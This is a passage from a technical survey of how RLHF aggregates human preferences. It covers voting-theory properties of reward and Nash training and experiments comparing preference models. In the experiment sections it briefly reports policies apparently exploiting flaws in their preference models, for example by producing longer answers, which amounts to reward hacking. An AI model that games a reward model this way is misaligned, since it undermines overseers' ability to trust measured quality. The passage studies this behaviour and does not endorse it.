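A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Since M = 2P − 1, this is the same as winning at least half the time, so for a single prompt the maximal lotteries are exactly the Nash policies without a KL penalty.

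Maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent, which means they always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the color example, the Nash policy writes blue no matter how many wordings of green the data contain. More generally, adding exact copies of a response does not change the probabilities of the other responses. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change them, no matter how close the copies are.

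Maximal lotteries can also shift in the wrong direction when opinions change. Suppose A beats B by a margin of x, B beats C by y and C beats A by z. The Nash policy produces A, B and C with probabilities proportional to y, z and x respectively. If more people come to prefer A to B, x rises, and the policy produces A less often and C more often.

Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that favors the Nash policy even for a developer who cares about average satisfaction. The result assumes that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with reward differences multiplied by η, so a larger η means more consistent choices. It evaluates a method by the worst-case ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward the method achieves. For large η, this ratio is about η/2 for the Nash policy, and no method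 that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. For Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty, the ratio is at least about η and at most of the order of η². These are worst cases, so either method may give the higher average in practice.

### Condorcet and Smith consistency

When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural replacement is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If A, B and C form a cycle but each beats D, the Smith set is A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if the model it trains produces only responses from this set.

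When no two responses are tied, the Nash policy writes only responses from the Smith set. If the game is restricted to members of that set, a Nash policy for the restricted game wins at least half the time against each member and more than half the time against any response outside the set. It therefore beats any policy that sometimes writes a response from outside the set, so no such policy can be a Nash policy of the full game.

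Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study what happens when the payoff is a function Ψ of the preference probability instead of the probability itself. Assuming that Ψ is continuous and there are no ties, they find the exact conditions under which each property holds. All three properties also require Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2.

| Property of the Nash policy | Condition on the payoff |
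|---|---|
| Writes the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2 |
| Also mixes responses if there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Writes only responses from the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The first condition is easy to meet. Shi and colleagues conclude that a learned preference model can predict the wrong probabilities and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it predicts every majority correctly. The last condition is exact antisymmetry, which means that whatever one player gains relative to a tie, the other must lose. Log-odds satisfy it, so a Nash policy trained on them is Smith consistent. Under Bradley-Terry, this objective reduces to ordinary reward maximization. The squared probability satisfies the first two conditions but not antisymmetry.

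GPM's predictions are antisymmetric. Averaging a pair model's predictions over both presentation orders makes them antisymmetric too. All these guarantees apply only to the game without a KL penalty.

### Why the game cannot reproduce shares of opinion

A Nash policy may mix responses, but the proportions need not match the population's preferences. If 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, the policy produces that answer every time. Some researchers want the policy to match a target distribution that reflects the diversity of opinion, a goal called preference matching. Under Bradley-Terry, a natural target gives each response its share of the total strength, so two responses with strengths of 3 and 2 would appear 60% and 40% of the time.

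Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth and learnable function of the pairwise preferences, used as the payoff, guarantees a unique Nash policy that equals the target, even if Bradley-Terry is correct. Reward training would match the target exactly with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. Such a reference policy is impractical for open-ended text, because nearly all possible strings are gibberish, but the result shows that training with a single score per response can still produce a diverse policy.

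### Rewards that share parameters

The Borda result assumes that training can set each response's reward independently. Under that assumption, if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward, a property economists call Pareto optimality. This is because anyone who prefers B to some third response must also prefer A to it, so A has the higher Borda score.

A real reward model uses the same parameters for every response, which can break the guarantee. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are linear in known features of the response. In their counterexample, each response has two features, x₁ and x₂. A majority of people judge responses by x₁ + x₂ and the rest by −x₁. The two groups rank three responses, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), in opposite orders. The best linear reward for these responses depends only on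 x₁.

The researchers then add a near-copy of each response, which barely changes the best reward. For example, the copy of (0, 0) could be at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but its reward is lower because its x₁ is lower. Disagreement over the other responses determines the direction of the reward, and one small unanimous preference is too weak to change it.

Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any of a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley-Terry. The same losses fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to follow the majority's order whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. Replacing individual votes with the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues also construct a voting rule that satisfies both, but it builds the ranking step by step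 instead of minimizing a loss, so it would not fit easily into ordinary training.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply the same analysis to written principles instead of people. Here, a violation of Pareto optimality means that a response can get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. They show that violations remain possible with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters.

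Changing the data works better. The differences between responses that are common or large in the comparisons influence training most. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards regain Pareto optimality if these differences point equally often in every direction of feature space and all have the same length. They suggest selecting or reweighting comparisons to approximate this. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) say that Hollender and Kraiczy's work also restores majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that majority consistency can still fail in this setting.

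Dong and colleagues study how finely a reward model should distinguish between responses. If a model cannot tell two responses in a preference cycle apart, it misses the difference between them, but the full cycle also doesn't appear among the responses it distinguishes. They divide the reward model's excess loss into a part due to missed differences, which shrinks as the representation becomes richer, and a part due to preferences that no score can fit, which tends to grow. On synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With unlimited data, however, a richer representation cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the scoring function can give the extra features no weight. The increase in loss beyond the intermediate level therefore probably comes from limited data or imperfect training.

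### The case for reward models

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect how voting theorems apply. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model learns from a few people's judgments of a few responses and has to predict what others would think of new responses to new prompts. A method that satisfies every axiom on the training pairs can still generalize badly, while a simple score may generalize well when most people agree.

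Dong and colleagues also cite a more specific defense by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who show that RLHF satisfies majority and Condorcet consistency if a single person labels each comparison. When the data contain every pair once, this holds because each label is the "majority" for its pair and a response's Borda score is the number of pairs it won. A response that won all its comparisons therefore comes first.

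This majority is only one person, however, who may not agree with the population. Suppose that, for each pair of colors, a developer asks one of the five voters at random. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, red wins both with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. Training is then more likely to favor red than blue, although blue is the Condorcet winner. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will average over their labels, which recovers the population's vote shares and therefore the ordinary Borda result.

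Asking several people about each pair and training on the majority's verdict avoids this. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already do so to reduce noise. The rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. With enough raters per pair, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranks blue, the Condorcet winner, first. This method requires several labels per pair and discards the size of each majority.

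### Proportional alignment as a third aim

Choosing either the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner can leave a large minority without the response it prefers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that split the population almost evenly. Without a KL penalty, reward training and Nash training both produce a model that gives only the slightly more popular response, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. The paper instead proposes population-proportional alignment, which requires a response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best.

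The simplest way to achieve it would be to pick a person at random and write that person's favorite response. But pairwise data do not always reveal people's favorites. Suppose half the population ranks A > B > C and the other half ranks C > B > A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favorite. If half instead rank B > A > C and the other half rank C > A > B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is now the favorite of half the population and A is nobody's favorite.

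Comparisons limit the share of people who can have each response as their favorite. Anyone whose favorite is y prefers it to every other response, so the share of such people cannot exceed y's lowest win rate. In the example with colors, the limits are 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green. These add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit. A fully proportional policy would therefore write red 40% of the time and blue 60%.

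Kim and colleagues' method estimates which group shares are consistent with the comparisons and builds a policy from them. They compare it with the alternatives on four properties, including monotonicity and bounded manipulation. Monotonicity means that a response never becomes less likely when people rank it higher. Bounded manipulation means that a group that misreports its preferences can raise the probability of its favorite response only up to a limit set by the group's size.

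| Method, without a KL penalty | Monotonicity | Pareto optimality | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulation | Works from pairwise data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random person's favorite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Proportional alignment conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because a proportional policy must sometimes produce a minority's favorite response even when a Condorcet winner exists. Kim and colleagues add an adjustable parameter that shifts the policy gradually from one aim toward the other. Collecting more comparisons from each person could also make the proportions more accurate. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to identify the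 mix of opinions.

The method counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second isn't guaranteed any share of the policy's answers. It also protects mistaken preferences as much as legitimate ones. If a tenth of raters like a false answer best, a fully proportional policy gives that answer a tenth of the time.

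## Experiments on whether the trained model changes

A developer gains from a richer preference model only if it leads to a better policy. To test whether it does, researchers can train the same base model twice, with the same data and optimizer, and change only the preference model. The studies of GPM and HRC include such comparisons. Experiments on Nash training usually change the objective, and some also change the preference model.

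### What a fair comparison needs

The scale of a preference model's predictions can affect training as much as their order. SPPO raises a response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus one half. If one preference model predicts a win rate of 0.9 and another predicts 0.7, the first therefore moves the policy twice as far. To correct for this, researchers can tune the step size for each preference model or compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting point.

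Answer length is harder to control for. AI judges tend to favor longer answers, and so can the preference models used in training. AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. It uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This adjustment may remove part of a real improvement when an answer is longer because it covers a point that the other one misses.

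Single training runs are also unreliable. Nan and colleagues trained each configuration three times, and the scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, mostly had standard deviations of one to three points. Two runs of the same method can easily differ by two or three points, so without repeated runs, a difference of that size between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

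Even a fair comparison might find no difference, because SPPO uses only each response's average win rate against the current samples. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and all three beat D and E with probability 0.8. In a sample with one of each, A, B and C all have an average win rate of 0.62, counting each response's win rate against itself as 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model that gives A, B and C equal scores predicts the same 0.62, so the policy update is identical. The cycle affects the update only when the policy generates A, B and C at different rates. If the five samples are A three times, B once and C once, a model that represents the cycle gives C an average of 0.58 and B an average of 0.42, while Bradley-Terry gives both 0.50.

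### GPM against Bradley-Terry

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using either GPM or a Bradley-Terry model to compare its responses. They used preference models of 2 and 8 billion parameters and two optimizers, SPPO and their own General Preference Optimization (GPO). GPO works like SPPO but replaces each response's average win rate with its average log-odds of winning. Under Bradley-Terry, those log-odds are the response's reward minus the average reward of the samples, so GPO becomes ordinary reward training repeated over several rounds.

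The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after the third round, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge.

| Preference model and optimizer | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 20% |
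| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 65% |

In all four settings, GPM raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled win rate. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but chance is less likely to produce the same pattern four times. The pattern was also the same in every setting with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, although one of the length-controlled differences was only 0.1 points.

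GPM's answers were longer than Bradley-Terry's in every round. Its length-controlled win rate was higher in only two comparisons across the table's four settings, both after the first round. The 2-billion-parameter GPM had been up to 7.4 points more accurate than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, so higher accuracy on a preference benchmark did not carry over to this measure of the policy.

The researchers also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. With the smaller preference models, training with GPM gave higher scores than training with Bradley-Terry in four of six comparisons. With the larger ones, it gave lower scores in all six. The policy trained using GPO and the larger GPM did worst, falling to 7.54 in the third round, below the untrained model's 8.03. Its answers were also 65% longer than those from Bradley-Terry training. It had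 probably learned to exploit a weakness in the preference model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM correctly favors comprehensive answers that are helpful, detailed and well written at the same time. That may be true, but a GPM that overrated long answers would produce the same win rates, and neither explanation involves cycles.

They also tried to control length during training by dividing the change in a response's log-probability by its length. After one round with the 2-billion-parameter preference models and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the length-controlled rates were almost identical, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry, but GPM's answers were still 8% longer. The researchers take this as a sign that normalization can help. However, both rates were lower than after one round of ordinary GPO, which gave 55.66% for GPM and 53.15% for Bradley-Terry, and normalization did not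 shorten the answers.

### HRC with the same optimizer

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeats the comparison and adds HRC, which combines a scalar reward with GPM's vectors. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, sampling five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They compared Bradley-Terry, two-plane GPM and two-plane HRC under SPPO, and also trained with HRC under a new optimizer, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). The table gives the results after the third round.

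| Preference model's base | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 41.78% | 40.08% | 40.9% | 8.08 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, SPPO | 43.16% | 40.25% | 42.1% | 7.70 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, SPPO | 46.99% | 43.00% | 43.6% | 8.11 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, DSPPO | 46.93% | 44.75% | 46.8% | 8.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 43.97% | 40.56% | 43.7% | 7.99 |
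| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, SPPO | 45.36% | 41.14% | 41.2% | 7.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, SPPO | 46.30% | 40.62% | 44.6% | 8.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, DSPPO | 44.79% | 41.90% | 44.7% | 7.86 |

The paper emphasizes the Arena-Hard result of 46.8% for the full method, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. Less than half of this difference comes from the preference model. Switching from Bradley-Terry to HRC under SPPO added 2.7 points, raising the score to 43.6%, and changing the optimizer added the other 3.2. With the larger, stronger preference model, HRC's lead under SPPO shrank to 0.9 points on Arena-Hard and was 0.06 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. All these differences are within the usual variation between runs, so the evidence that HRC produces a better policy is weak.

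GPM did better here than in the original study. Its length-controlled win rate was slightly higher than Bradley-Terry's with both preference models, and its answers were only 2% to 6% longer. On Arena-Hard, one method scored higher with the smaller preference model and the other scored higher with the larger one. Using the same loss constant for every preference model may explain part of the change, but the policy and the judge also differed.

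The researchers describe GPM's longer answers as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits flaws in the reward. But under SPPO, HRC's answers were even longer, and only DSPPO made them shorter than GPM's.

### What the new optimizer changes

DSPPO is SPPO with a preference model that changes each round. In round t, DSPPO multiplies HRC's reward difference by 1 + 1/√t and HRC's GPM term, which is meant to represent cyclic preferences, by 1 − 1/√t.

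| Round | Weight on the reward difference | Weight on the GPM term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The policy therefore trains on a scalar reward alone in the first round, and the GPM term never reaches half its normal weight. After the first round, DSPPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of the four methods with both preference models (40.33% and 39.84%), but results on Arena-Hard were mixed. Removing the cyclic term should have reduced performance if modeling cycles were the main source of HRC's gains.

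The researchers also reversed the schedule, so that the first round used only the GPM term. With the larger preference model, the policy trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.66% after three rounds. The rate was 33.13% before training, 40.62% with fixed weights and 41.90% with the normal schedule. They conclude that training should begin with stable, transitive preferences. The reversed schedule still improved on the untrained model, which also fits the earlier finding that HRC's GPM term contains a hidden reward, since a purely cyclic signal should do little to raise the overall quality of answers.

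DSPPO's advantage may come from larger policy updates rather than from the balance between the two terms. Doubling the reward difference makes the predicted probabilities more extreme and so moves the policy further, much as a larger step would. Applying the same schedule to a Bradley-Terry model, which has only the reward term, would test this. The experiment on a larger policy, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also lacks a comparison that would isolate DSPPO's effect. HRC with DSPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.20% and Bradley-Terry with SPPO reached 48.79%, but HRC was not run with SPPO.

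The study checks its AI judge more thoroughly than most. One person labeled 500 pairs of AlpacaEval answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 88% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini also ranked HRC with DSPPO first, GPM second and Bradley-Terry third. These checks make it less likely that the ranking depends on one judge's biases. They cannot rule out luck in training, because all the judges compared answers from the same policies, and they don't test for a bias toward longer answers that people and AI judges share.

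### Nash training on summaries

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which introduced Nash-MD, compared the method with reward training on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a pair model and a Bradley-Terry reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. The pair model was slightly more accurate on held-out data (about 78% versus 76%). The researchers then trained policies for 10,000 steps and had PaLM 2, a much larger language model, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

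The table shows how often Nash-MD beat the reward-trained policy with different shares of the reference policy in the opponent. The margins of error are at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against reward training |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 1/8 | 59.8% |
| 1/4 | 51.9% |
| 3/8 | 56.1% |
| 1/2 | 50.1% |
| 5/8 | 43.6% |
| 3/4 | 28.4% |
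| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

All eight versions used the same preference model, so the choice of opponent alone moved the win rate from 15% to 60%. The policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94% of the time, but the reward-trained policy beat the reference policy 99% of the time. The researchers suspect that training against a fixed opponent led the policy to exploit errors in the preference model.

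The researchers say that their experiment does not show whether Nash-MD or reward training is better, although Nash-MD's best result appears to be a clear win. The two approaches used different preference models as well as different objectives, and the researchers did not try to optimize every setting. Comparing the reward-trained policy with the best of eight Nash-MD versions also favors Nash-MD. Win rates of 59.8%, 51.9% and 56.1% for neighboring shares suggest that some of the differences come from chance in training. The win rates are also not adjusted for length. Running Nash-MD on probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model would separate the effect of the objective from that of the preference model.

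### Nash Prox and online DPO

Tiapkin and colleagues compared three objectives using the same preference model. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with Nash Prox, online IPO and online DPO. The online versions of IPO and DPO train on fresh samples from the policy. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model compared the responses during training, and a 27-billion-parameter one judged the results.

Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO. The 99.9% margins of error are 1.7 percentage points, so the judge's preferences between these particular policies are clear, but the margins do not appear to cover variation between training runs. Online DPO, which relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, won 52.8% of comparisons with online IPO, a Nash method. Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its extra KL penalty, and a similar penalty might improve online DPO too.

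By contrast, in an artificial game that Tiapkin and colleagues built so that no Bradley-Terry model could fit the preferences, online DPO diverged and Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium. The objective can therefore matter a great deal when preferences depart strongly enough from Bradley-Terry. Online DPO's good result with the language model suggests that the preferences in that experiment did not depart that far, or that the departures had little effect on training.

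### ENPO and a judge that cannot have cycles

Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, the practical version of their exploratory Nash method, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They compared it with INPO, a Nash method without deliberate exploration, and XPO, an exploratory version of DPO. Each method ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with preferences supplied by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

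| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 47.1 ± 1.5% | 40.8 ± 0.6% | 45.3 ± 2.6% |
| INPO, default step | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 45.8 ± 0.5% | 50.8 ± 1.9% |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0 ± 1.3% | 44.3 ± 0.8% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
| INPO, step eight times larger | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 26.8 ± 1.6% | 17.7 ± 5.4% |
| DENPO, step eight times larger | 58.3 ± 1.0% | 47.9 ± 1.5% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

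At the default step size, DENPO was slightly behind INPO. It did better when the researchers took larger steps and weakened the KL penalty, changes that ruined INPO's policy. With each method at its best step size, DENPO led by 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Each method was run three times, and on that evidence the first lead is convincing and the other two are less certain. The three methods also differed in how many responses they sampled and which pairs they kept.

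The Skywork model is a Bradley-Terry reward model, so its preferences contain no cycles that could explain DENPO's advantage or INPO's lead over XPO. Nash methods can evidently produce better policies than a DPO-style method even when a scalar reward determines every preference. The experiment supports the way Nash methods update the policy, but it does not test richer preference models.

### Ordinary classification instead of Bradley-Terry

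A simpler alternative keeps one score per response but drops the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, transforming the rewards without changing their order doesn't change which answer is kept.

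Their method splits each comparison into two training examples, labeling the preferred response a winner and the other a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict whether a response is a winner, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Any standard classification software can train the classifier, because it isn't given information about which responses were compared.

If the data cover all pairs equally, the voters who ranked red, blue and green in the previous section give red a win rate of 70%, blue 60% and green 20%. The classifier's rewards are the log-odds of these rates, which are 0.85, 0.41 and −1.39. Both methods rank red first, but the reward gap between red and blue is 0.44 for the classifier and 0.31 for Bradley-Terry. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the reference policy's odds of red against blue by about 83 under the classifier's rewards and 21 under Bradley-Terry's.

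Order consistency is therefore enough for picking the best of several samples, but not for training with a KL penalty. A developer could partly compensate for this by tuning β. The classifier also cannot correct for the strength of a response's opponents. If a good response is compared only with excellent ones, the classifier's training data mostly shows it losing, while Bradley-Terry can adjust for how good those other responses were.

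Sun and colleagues compared classification with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of annotation noise and five random seeds. They report that classification was an effective alternative. This is a far broader test than the experiments with GPM or HRC, but it covers only reward models that give each response one score. It suggests that a reward model can be useful without the exact Bradley-Terry likelihood.

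They also question the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two samples from one model are often similar in quality, so raters can easily choose the worse one. In their example with normally distributed quality, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and 84.3% when the variance between responses is ten times larger. Comparing responses to different prompts increases the average difference in quality, and the researchers prove that under certain assumptions it makes labels more accurate on average.

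### Small models and unmeasured cycles

The largest policy in these experiments is a compressed version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use. Larger preference models might make fewer errors for a policy to exploit, or they might detect real cycles that small ones miss. HRC's smaller lead with the 8-billion-parameter preference model is a reason for caution, but it is only one comparison.

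AI judges also decided every comparison between trained policies. The only human judgments of the policies' answers were the 500 labels used to check GPT-4o-mini in the HRC study. If human preferences contain cycles that AI judgments don't, these experiments could miss the main benefit of modeling those cycles.

Bradley-Terry remains heavily used for learning rewards in RLHF, according to an October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues. Their description is not evidence that any particular company tested the alternatives and rejected them.

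Neither the GPM study nor the HRC study reports how often the preferences used to train the policies formed cycles. Counting cycles would take little extra computation, because five responses to a prompt contain only ten trios, and GPM or HRC can compare every pair using just the five sets of outputs that training already requires. If cycles were rare, the small differences between policies would be expected. If they were common, researchers could compare the policies on the prompts with cycles, where a richer preference model is most likely to make a difference.
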